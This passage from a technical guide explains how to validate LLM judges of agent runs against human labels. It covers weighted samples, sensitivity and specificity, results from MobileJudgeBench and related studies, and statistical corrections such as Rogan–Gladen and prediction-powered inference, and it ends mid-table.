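Each labelled run that the grader passed represents eight runs, and each one it failed represents two. With these weights, the grader's sensitivity is 95% (760 of 800) and its specificity is 80% (160 of 200). It wrongly passes 40 runs and wrongly rejects 40. Without the weights, the developer would calculate a sensitivity of 83% (95 of 115) and a specificity of 94% (80 of 85), and would wrongly conclude that the grader mostly errs by rejecting good runs.

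*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) used this design to check an LLM judge of agents that operate desktop software. The judge, built on GPT-5.4, scored each run from 0 to 1 and accepted those that scored at least 0.75. For each of 16 applications, three annotators who could not see the scores labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs, 480 of each in total. They labelled each run a full success, a partial success or a failure, and only a full success counted as a pass.

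Annotators rated 475 of the 480 accepted runs as full successes, a precision of 99.0%, and the other five as partial successes. They rated 25 of the 480 rejected runs (5.2%) as full successes. After weighting each application by its actual acceptance rate, which ranged from 46% to 59%, Shi and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the annotators on 97.0% of runs. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 99%. The judge accepted about 53% of runs when about 55% were full successes, so it understated the pass rate by about two percentage points.

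The paper calls the 5.2% a "false-negative rate", but that term usually means the share of successes that a grader rejects, which was about 4.6% here. The two figures are close because about half the runs succeeded, but they can differ widely. In the example with 1,000 runs, 20% of the rejected runs were successes, but the grader rejected only 5% of all successes.

The judge's results also depend on the strict definition of success. Of the 480 rejected runs, 406 were partial successes. If those had counted as passes, the judge would still have made no false passes, but its sensitivity would have been only about 56%.

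Shi and colleagues describe 1.0% as an upper bound on the share of accepted runs that were not full successes, but it is an estimate from a sample, and the true share could be as high as about 2.4%. The figures for single applications are even less certain. The annotators found no errors among the 30 accepted runs for the email program Thunderbird, but even if 10% of the runs the judge accepted for Thunderbird were errors, a sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time.

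### Labelling the runs

Annotators should not see the grader's verdict or explanation before they decide. A confident explanation could persuade an annotator who would otherwise have noticed the fault, and agreement would then partly measure how persuasive the grader is. The developer should also mix the passed and failed runs and hide which agent produced each one.

The annotators need the full pass definition and enough evidence to apply it. For an itinerary, that means the tool responses, the travel times from a map and the itemised prices, since people also miss two-minute connections and accept rounded totals. It helps if they record a verdict on each condition before the overall verdict, because this shows which conditions cause disagreements.

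*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* describes MobileJudgeBench, a large labelled dataset of 931 runs by four phone agents on 289 tasks from six existing benchmarks, covering 59 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four of them judging each run independently. They could play a run as a video or go through it step by step, with screenshots from before and after each action. They could also read the agent's reasoning, but false claims in such reasoning have misled LLM judges and might mislead people too.

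On average, two annotators gave the same verdict on a run 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed, they discussed the run and agreed on a final label. The finished dataset has 492 successes (52.8%) and 439 failures.

Discussion works well when one annotator has overlooked something, such as a closing day, but a confident annotator may talk a colleague out of a correct verdict. A majority vote among three annotators avoids this, although it cannot correct an oversight that two of them share. With either method, the original labels are worth keeping because they are the only record of how often the annotators disagreed. If a disagreement reveals a gap in the pass definition, the developer should fix the definition, then relabel and regrade every run the change affects.

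A count of the annotators' votes is more informative than the majority verdict alone. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* had three annotators check 100 travel requests that three language models had all judged impossible to fulfil. A majority of the annotators agreed with the models on 97 requests, but all three agreed with them on only 87. Like a review of only a grader's passes, this check could not reveal impossible requests that the models had missed, because it included only requests they had called impossible.

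### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Published work most often reports agreement, or accuracy, the share of runs on which the grader's verdict matches the human label. Agreement does not show the direction of the errors, so a grader with 90% agreement may produce a pass rate anywhere from ten points too low to ten points too high.

In MobileJudgeBench, two judges graded the benchmark's 205 AndroidWorld runs using the same prompt but different underlying models. According to the annotators, 78 of the runs (38%) succeeded. The published figures imply that each judge was wrong on 23 runs. The GPT-5.2 judge made 19 false fails and 4 false passes, while the judge using Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, made 5 false fails and 18 false passes.

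| | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labels | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 94% |
| Specificity | 97% | 86% |
| Raw pass rate (annotators: 38%) | 31% | 44% |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for the matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = gh + (1-g)(1-h)$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, *g* is the share of runs the grader passes, *h* is the share the annotators pass, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Kappa helps identify a grader whose agreement is high only because most runs have the same outcome. If the annotators pass 90 of 100 runs, a grader that passes every run has 90% agreement but a kappa of 0.

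Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors either, as the table demonstrates. It also changes with the agent's success rate. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the runs succeed and 0.59 if nine in ten do. Kappas from samples with very different success rates are therefore not comparable.

Sensitivity and specificity show the direction of the errors, but they are averages over many kinds of run. A travel grader with 95% specificity might miss every visit to a closed museum if the sample contains only a few such visits. The developer should also calculate both rates separately for each condition, as far as the sample allows.

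### Sampling error

Suppose a labelled sample contains 120 successful runs and the grader passes 96 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 0.80, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p̂* = 0.80, *n* = 120 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The grader may be marking 14% to 28% of good runs as failures. The developer would need about four times as many successes to halve the interval's width. If the grader passed 384 out of 480, the interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.83.

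Only successful runs count toward the estimate of sensitivity. To get 120 successes from an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, annotators would have to label about 200 runs. The other 80 or so, the failures, would be used to estimate specificity.

The Wilson formula assumes that the runs are independent, but several attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason and may mislead the grader in the same way. MobileJudgeBench accounts for this with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of tasks at random with replacement 2,000 times, keeping all the runs of each task together, and recalculates the results for each set. The middle 95% of those results gives the interval. For the most accurate judge, with 90.9% accuracy, the interval runs from 88.7% to 92.9%. A bootstrap also suits a weighted sample, to which the Wilson formula doesn't directly apply. For such a sample, the developer resamples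 the passed and failed groups separately and applies the weights each time.

The grader's inconsistency also adds some error. The same researchers graded 100 runs three times with each of two judges. The verdict changed at least once on six runs with one judge and on four with the other.

### Thirty judges on the same runs

MobileJudgeBench is especially useful because it tested many judges on the same labelled runs. The researchers combined six grading methods with five underlying models, all from 2025, to make 30 judges. Five of the methods came from earlier benchmarks:

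- SPA-Bench's method shows the judge every screenshot, with marks where the agent tapped.
- AndroidArena's describes the actions and screens in text.
- AgentRewardBench's, from Lù and colleagues, uses the last screenshot, a list of what is on the screen and a summary of the steps.
- A3, another phone benchmark, has two methods. One looks only at the final screen, while the other splits the task into necessary sub-goals and checks each.

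The sixth method, a simple one the researchers designed for comparison, lists the agent's actions alongside up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots.

The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The table shows five of the judges. The error in the overall pass rate can be calculated from the published precision and sensitivity. The last column gives the average size of the error in the researchers' separate pass-rate estimates for each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks.

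| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error in overall pass rate | Average error per agent and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 96% | 85% | +5 points | 6.4 points |
| AgentRewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 87% | 87% | −1 point | 4.2 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 98% | 60% | +18 points | 17.3 points |
| A3 sub-goals, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 82% | 78% | +1 point | 8.6 points |
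| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 67% | 93% | −14 points | 14.8 points |

The most accurate judge did not give the best estimate of the pass rate. AgentRewardBench's method with Claude made more errors, but its false passes and false failures were almost equal in number, so they mostly cancelled out. The two Qwen judges had nearly the same accuracy, yet one overstated the overall pass rate by 18 percentage points and the other by 1.

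About a fifth of the A3 judge's verdicts were wrong, but its overall estimate was almost exactly right because the errors happened to cancel. They didn't cancel as well for individual agents and benchmarks, where its estimates were off by an average of 8.6 points. Some of that error is chance, because each estimate covered only 19 to 67 runs, but AgentRewardBench's method with Claude had half the average error on the same runs. A developer who wants to compare several agents therefore needs a grader with few false positives and few false negatives.

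### Which measures predict a good estimate

The researchers also tested which measures of a judge's quality predict how well it estimates pass rates. They ranked the 30 judges on each measure and correlated the ranking with the judges' average errors. A correlation of −1 would mean that a better score always went with a smaller error. They also correlated each ranking with how well the judges reproduced the human ranking of the agents, where the best possible correlation is 1. Among the measures, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

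| Measure | Correlation with pass-rate error | Correlation with correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | −0.79 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | −0.77 | 0.89 |
| F1 | −0.72 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | −0.33 | 0.74 |
| Precision | −0.22 | 0.00 |

Precision was nearly useless for both purposes. The 95% interval for its correlation with the pass-rate error ran from −0.36 to 0.05, so there may be no relationship. A judge can have high precision because it is too strict. The judge with the highest precision, 92.3%, missed 36% of the successes, and its pass rates were off by an average of 15.9 points.

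Balanced accuracy did best because a judge can only score well on it by making few errors on both successes and failures. It still doesn't replace looking at the two rates separately, since the two Qwen judges in the earlier table had similar balanced accuracies of 79.0% and 79.9%. The researchers measured the judges' quality and their pass-rate errors on the same 931 runs, so the correlations might be weaker on new runs. Plain accuracy did almost as well partly because about half of the runs succeeded. It would be a worse guide with a very strong or very weak agent.

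### Screenshots, models and cost

The simple method let the researchers change one input at a time. Screenshots mattered most. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 83.8% with only the last screenshot to 90.8% with up to 48. Twelve higher-resolution screenshots with the same total number of pixels did about as well (90.3%), but 192 tiny ones lowered accuracy to 86.7%. Choosing screenshots from moments when something important seemed to happen was no better than spacing them evenly (89.3% versus 89.6% with a limit of eight screenshots).

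In another test, the researchers gave the judge three full-size screenshots and added a text outline of each screen, the agent's reasoning, or both. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, no addition changed accuracy by more than 0.3 points. With GPT-5-mini, adding the reasoning raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9%, and adding both raised it to 90.1%. In the medical study by Ghafouri, by contrast, the agent's reasoning did not help the judges. The reasoning may have helped here because it described steps missing from the three screenshots, so this result is not a strong reason to include it when the judge has the complete record.

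More complicated methods were not reliably better. The simple method was significantly more accurate than the five older methods in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it tied with SPA-Bench's method while using about 3,500 tokens per run instead of 21,900. WebJudge, the three-step grader for web agents, scored 87.6% with the same model but used 20 times as many tokens as the simple method. A small version of WebJudge that its developers had trained on web runs scored only 76.3% on these phone runs, worse than all 30 judges.

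Among the four stronger methods, the underlying model accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy, and the method accounted for 11%.

### Strict and lenient models

Changing the underlying model can switch a grader from overstating the pass rate to understating it, as with WebJudge on web tasks. SPA-Bench's method overstated the pass rate by about 5 points with GPT-5-mini and about 18 with Qwen2.5-VL, but understated it by about 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

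To find out why, the researchers looked at the runs that at least four of the five older methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were false fails. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, and 71 were false passes. Only 22 runs were on both lists.

Judges using GPT-5-mini erred most often by relying too much on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the folder the user wanted and then moved to another screen, so the judges marked the run as a failure. Other judges marked runs as failures because they did not recognise an unfamiliar sign of success or because the change never appeared on the screen. Judges using Qwen2.5-VL mostly overlooked a condition or accepted an incomplete result. For example, they passed an agent that had to find the nearest car park but opened one without comparing distances. Judges using either model sometimes passed a failed run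 because the final screen looked right.

A travel grader could go wrong in the same two ways. A strict model might mark an itinerary as failed because it misses a fare confirmation early in the record, while a lenient one might accept any hotel when the user asked for the nearest. Reading 20 or 30 errors from the labelled sample is usually enough to see which kind is more common.

Combining judges lets evaluators adjust how strict the grading is. With GPT-5-mini, requiring at least three of the six methods to pass a run gave a precision of 90.0% and a sensitivity of 93.3%, which would overstate the pass rate by about 2 points. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered sensitivity to 67.4%, which would understate the pass rate by about 15 points. The simple judge's stated confidence did not help, because the judge reported high confidence in at least 95% of its verdicts with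 every model.

The researchers also checked whether judges were lenient towards agents built on the same family of models, and found no sign of this across all six methods. Qwen2.5-VL was 8.8 points harsher on its own family's failed runs, after adjusting for how the other judges treated the same runs. But with the simple method alone, GPT-5-mini was 11 points more likely to pass its own family's failures. That estimate is based on 56 failed runs and has an interval of about 1 to 21 points. It is therefore worth calculating specificity separately for an agent from the same model family as the grader.

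### Training agents on the judges' verdicts

The researchers also tested a judge's verdicts as a training signal. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a small phone agent, on the easier AndroidWorld tasks, with rewards from either the benchmark's own rule-based checks or the simple judge running on one of three models. They then used the rule-based checks to measure each trained agent's success on all 116 types of task.

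| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Best success rate | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Judge with GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| Judge with GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Judge with Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The rule-based checks had an advantage because they also determined the final scores, so their result is best treated as an upper limit.

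Comparing the two equally accurate judges tests whether false passes harm training more than false fails. At its best point during training, the agent that learned from the stricter GPT-5.2 judge was 1.5 points ahead of the one that learned from Qwen2.5-VL, but they were tied at the end. The reported computing time suggests that the researchers trained only one agent with each source of reward, so a gap this small could easily be chance. Precision also cannot be all that matters, because the GPT-5-mini judge was less precise than the GPT-5.2 judge but produced a better agent.

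### When the human labels are wrong

The best judge in MobileJudgeBench matched the final labels on 90.9% of runs, while pairs of annotators agreed on only 88.4%. A single annotator could still be more reliable than the judge, because when two annotators disagree about a pass or fail verdict, only one of them is wrong. If annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 88.4% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time. The true figure could be lower if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

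When most runs succeed, a few wrong labels can greatly lower a grader's measured specificity. Suppose an agent succeeds on 180 of 200 runs, and the annotators mislabel 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. They will label 9 successes as failures and 1 failure as a success. A perfect grader would disagree with them on 9 of the 28 runs labelled as failures, so its measured specificity would be 68% instead of 100%. Before concluding that a grader is too lenient, the developer should have someone recheck the label of every run marked as a failure, including those where the grader agreed with the annotators.

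Disagreement among annotators also limits how closely any grader can match them. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, three annotators scored 100 of GPT-5.1's travel conversations from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The LLM judge's scores differed from an annotator's by 0.52 points on average, and the annotators' scores differed from the median of the three by 0.48. *GroupTravelBench* made the same comparison on 100 runs by four agents, scored on five criteria. The average differences were 0.77 for the judge and 0.62 for the annotators.

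These human figures, 0.48 in one study and 0.62 in the other, are the lowest average error any judge could have had. If the annotators give a run 2, 4 and 5, for example, a judge that gives the median score of 4 will be 1 point away from them on average, and a judge that gives any other score will be further away. The judges came within 0.04 and 0.15 points of these limits.

With three scores, the average difference between pairs is always twice the average distance from the median, so the annotators differed from one another by an average of 0.96 points in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* and 1.24 in *GroupTravelBench*. The judges were closer to the annotators than the annotators were to each other, but this measure favours a judge that keeps to the middle of the range. A developer can check for this by calculating the error of a hypothetical judge that gives every run the most common score.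 If the real judge's error is only slightly lower, it is weak evidence that the judge grades well.

Neither study tested whether the grader could distinguish successful plans from failed ones. A grader's score can differ from an annotator's by only half a point and still fall on the other side of the cut-off, so validating a pass rate requires pass-or-fail verdicts from both.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters the grader

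If a developer rechecks only the runs where the annotators' labels differ from the grader's verdicts, any corrections can only move the labels towards those verdicts. The recheck will fix some real annotator mistakes, but it will miss the runs where the annotators and the grader made the same mistake.

Suppose that the true state of 200 labelled runs is as follows:

| | Runs |
|---|---|
| Annotators and grader both right | 174 |
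| Only the grader wrong | 12 |
| Only the annotators wrong | 8 |
| Both wrong | 6 |

The grader is right on 182 runs, or 91%. It initially agrees with the labels on 180 runs, or 90%, because the 6 runs where both are wrong count as agreement and the 8 where only the annotators are wrong count as disagreement. If the developer rechecks the 20 disagreements and corrects those 8 labels, agreement rises to 188 runs, or 94%, which is a worse estimate of the grader's 91% accuracy than the original 90%.

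To avoid this bias, the developer can also have the reviewer recheck a random sample of the agreements, without saying which runs are agreements and which are disagreements. If the reviewer rechecks 60 of the 180 agreements and finds 2 shared mistakes, the developer can estimate that there are about 6 in all, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20. If there is no time for this, the original agreement rate is the safer figure to report. Discussions between annotators do not cause the same bias if they happen before anyone sees the grader's verdicts, because the choice of which runs to discuss then does not depend on the grader.

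A similar gap affects the second judge in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*. The researchers read the 50 cases where it lowered a score, and took the small number as a sign that the first judge was generally reliable. But both judges used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so they could have missed the same invented facts. To find out how often that happened, someone would have to read a random sample of the other 1,450 conversations.

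## Turning verdicts into a corrected pass rate

A developer who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct its raw pass rate. Both figures come from a limited number of labels, so the correction adds uncertainty. With a weak grader, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the success rate among the labelled runs alone.

### How the true rate becomes the raw rate

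A grader passes a run either because the run succeeded and the grader recognised this, or because the run failed and the grader missed the fault. If θ is the true pass rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the raw pass rate *p* is the sum of the two shares:

$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

In the earlier example, the agent succeeds on 60% of its runs and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so the raw pass rate is 0.48 + 0.02, or 50%.

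Collecting the terms in θ turns the formula into a straight line:

$$p = (s+c-1)\,\theta + (1-c)$$

The slope, *s* + *c* − 1, is 0.75 here. If a second agent succeeds on 50% of its runs, its raw pass rate will be 42.5%, so a true gap of 10 points between the agents shrinks to 7.5. The better agent still has the higher raw pass rate, provided the grader has the same error rates on both agents' runs. Statisticians call the slope Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose passes are unrelated to success.

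False passes and false fails cancel at only one true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{1-c}{(1-s)+(1-c)}$$

For this grader that rate is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The grader overstates the pass rate of any agent whose true rate is below 20% and understates that of any agent above it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, whose errors cancel at a true pass rate of 75%. If an agent improved from 50% to 90%, that judge's raw pass rate would go from 60% to 84%. Because the judge would overstate the early pass rate and understate the later one, the measured gain would be 24 points instead of 40.

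Grading more runs does not correct the raw pass rate. With 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval around a raw pass rate of 50% extends about 3.1 points each way, which excludes the true rate of 60%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals built this way almost never contained the true rate unless it was close to the point where the grader's errors cancel.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives the true rate in terms of the raw one:

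$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. In the example, the corrected pass rate is (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 60%.

A developer never knows *s* and *c* exactly. Suppose the grader has passed 500 of 1,000 runs, and annotators have labelled a separate random sample of 200 runs by the same agent, with these results:

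| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Run failed | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 96 of 120 and the estimated specificity 76 of 80. The variance of the corrected rate combines the sampling error in all three inputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

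Here *n* is the 1,000 graded runs, *m*<sub>1</sub> the 120 labelled successes and *m*<sub>0</sub> the 80 labelled failures. The 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 7.5 points. Using only the 200 labels gives 60% plus or minus 6.8 points, so in this case the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

This happens because dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 magnifies every sampling error. Lee and colleagues calculated how good a judge must be for this correction to beat using the labels alone, assuming unlimited graded runs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for an agent that succeeds on half its runs, and about 93% for one that succeeds on 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which also compares models'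 answers.

The annotators' effort can also go where it reduces the error most. By Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb, the best ratio of labelled failures to labelled successes is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{1-s}}$$

which is one to two in the example. With 67 failures and 133 successes the margin would be 7.4 points, against 7.8 with 100 of each. That is a small gain, and a developer can only approximate the split, since nobody knows which runs succeeded until someone has labelled them.

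Very weak graders make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured Youden's J for two LLM judges that marked other models' answers to exam questions. Mistral Large, judging answers by Gemma 3, had a J of 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because that interval includes zero, the judge's passes in biology may be unrelated to success, and dividing by such a J can produce almost any corrected pass rate. The formula sometimes gives impossible values even with a good grader. If the example's grader passed only 3% of an agent's runs, the corrected pass rate would be −2.7%.

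### Subtracting the grader's average error

Instead of estimating two error rates, a developer can estimate how far the grader's verdicts are from the labels on average, and remove that difference. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let *v* be the grader's verdict and *y* the human label. The estimate is

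$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j - y_j)$$

where the first sum covers the *n* runs with only a verdict and the second covers the *m* labelled runs. In the example, the grader passed 100 of the 200 labelled runs and the annotators passed 120, so the grader's average error is −10 points. Subtracting it from 50% gives 60%. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator", and the combined method of Dudík and colleagues repairs the direct method in much the same way.

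The 95% interval adds the sampling error of the two averages:

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{v-y}^2}{m}}$$

The verdicts have a variance, σ<sub>*v*</sub>², of 0.25. The errors have a smaller variance, 0.13, because the error is zero on 172 of the 200 labelled runs. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00065), or 5.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would be 4.3 points.

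The method makes no assumption about how the grader works or how accurate it is, but it requires that the labelled runs and the other runs come from the same population. It also requires that the developer did not use the labelled runs to build or adjust the grader, because the correction would then probably be too small.

A poor grader can still make this estimate noisier than the labels alone. The remedy is to give the verdicts a weight, λ:

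$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{v}_{\text{graded}} - \bar{v}_{\text{labelled}})$$

The estimate starts from the average label, ȳ, and adjusts it if the grader passes a different share of the graded runs than of the labelled ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that with a suitable λ its variance is guaranteed to be no larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone. In the example, the best λ is 0.6, which cuts the margin to 5.0 points.

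### Choosing between the corrections

All these methods give exactly 60% when the grader passes 500 of the 1,000 runs. They differ if it passes, say, 530:

| Method | Estimate with 530 passes | Margin, *s* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.95 | Margin, both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 64.0% | ±7.5 | ±4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 63.0% | ±5.9 | ±4.3 |
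| The same, with the best λ | 61.8% | ±5.0 | ±3.9 |

The margins are for the original example, in percentage points. The grader passed 50% of the labelled runs and 53% of the others. Chance alone often produces a difference this large between samples of 200 and 1,000 runs. Rogan–Gladen treats the three-point difference as real and enlarges it to four points, plain prediction-powered inference leaves it unchanged, and the weighted version reduces it to 1.8.

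But sometimes such a difference is real, and then Rogan–Gladen has the advantage. Suppose the developer reuses an old labelled set with 100 successes and 100 failures. The grader passes 80 of the successes and 5 of the failures, so its average error is −7.5 points, and plain prediction-powered inference corrects the raw 50% to 57.5%. The weighted version, with λ still at 0.6, gives 54.5% because it relies more on the labelled set, whose success rate differs from that of the new runs. Rogan–Gladen still gives 60%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix of successes and failures. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a true rate of 50%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct as they varied the success rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%, while the alternatives drifted.

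The choice of method depends mainly on where the labels came from. If they came from a fresh random sample of the runs being evaluated, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference is the better default. Rogan–Gladen suits labels from other runs, but only if the grader's two error rates are the same on those runs as on the ones being evaluated.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and a random labelled sample, plain prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that the weighted version, with the best λ, is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be without further assumptions. Two other methods reach the same limit. One is maximum likelihood, which looks for the values of θ, *s* and *c*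 that best explain all the data at once. The other needs only a calculator:

1. Among the labelled runs that the grader passed, find the share that succeeded. In the example this is 96 of 100.
2. Do the same for the labelled runs that the grader failed, here 24 of 100.
3. Apply the two shares to all 1,200 runs. If the grader passed 630 and failed 570, the estimate is (630 × 0.96 + 570 × 0.24) / 1,200, or 61.8%.

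This version also works without extra weights when annotators labelled equal numbers of passed and failed runs, as long as step 3 uses the grader's totals from a representative set of runs. Rogan–Gladen and ordinary prediction-powered inference need the weights described for such samples.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the efficient methods gave intervals typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient methods.

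Even efficient methods cannot make a weak judge useful, though. The same team tried all of the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using roughly 40 to 50 human votes as labels for each pair of models. The efficient methods' 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula for that many votes, without a judge, gives a width of about 23 to 26 points. The judges' values of *s* + *c* − 1 ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, too low for their verdicts to add useful information to so few votes.

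Accepting a little bias can reduce the variance further. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use maximum likelihood but restrict the grader's error rates to plausible ranges calculated from the labelled sample. For a grader that passed 96 of 120 labelled successes, the method would consider only sensitivities between about 0.75 and 0.84. This prevents the fit from choosing implausible error rates when labels are scarce. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with the standard methods. Splitting the runs by the grader's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both gains were largest with few labels. However, the estimate will be biased if the ranges exclude the true error rates.

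### How many labels a grader can save

A useful way to express a grader's value is to ask how many extra labels it is worth. With an unlimited number of graded runs and the best λ, each label does the work of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.54, so each label would count as about 2.2. With only 1,000 graded runs the figure is 1.8, which means that the 200 labels are as informative as about 364 would be on their own. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would raise it to 3.0.

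Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts are collected. The theorem applies when labels and verdicts are pass-or-fail, the labelled sample is random, and the correction method is unbiased. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give continuous scores.

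Counting outcomes shows why. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 runs, and the grader's verdicts are right on 90. The agent's successes are the true passes plus the false fails, and the grader's correct verdicts are the true passes plus the true fails. Both totals are 90, so the false fails equal the true fails, and half of the runs the grader fails are successes. A less accurate grader would do worse. At best, a grader with 90% accuracy catches all ten failures and wrongly fails ten successes, which makes ρ² about 0.44 and each label worth 1.8 labels without the grader. The same calculation for other agents that succeed more than half the time, with a grader that does better than chance, gives a maximum of twice the agent's success rate, so only a nearly perfect agent approaches the factor of two.

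The limit doesn't apply to the grader in the running example because its verdicts are right on 86% of runs, while the agent succeeds on only 60%. If the agent improved to 95%, the same grader would be right on about 81% of runs, and each label would be worth only 1.2 labels used without the grader, even with unlimited verdicts. A grader that saves a lot of annotation may therefore save very little once the agent improves.

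In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a factor above two, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. Checking an itinerary can be easier than writing one, especially for a grader with tool responses and code, so a travel grader may do better than a judge that has to answer the exam question itself. The grader's accuracy is what matters, whatever the size of its underlying model.

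### Using scores instead of verdicts

Many graders produce a score, which the developer can either average across tasks or convert to a pass or fail using a cut-off. Suppose a grader gives each of 100 itineraries a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are successful. The scores are well calibrated, and their average equals the true pass rate. But if the developer counts every score above 0.5 as a pass, the reported rate will be 100%, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it will be 0%.

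Averaging works only if the scores are close to actual chances of success. The raw scores of a reward model or an LLM judge often are not, as the large calibration errors of some versions of Shum and colleagues' coding grader showed. A developer can use the labelled sample to convert them. In this example, annotators have labelled 200 runs and the grader has scored another 1,000:

| Grader's score | Unlabelled runs | Labelled runs | Labelled runs that succeeded |
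|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 300 | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 300 | 60 | 33 (55%) |
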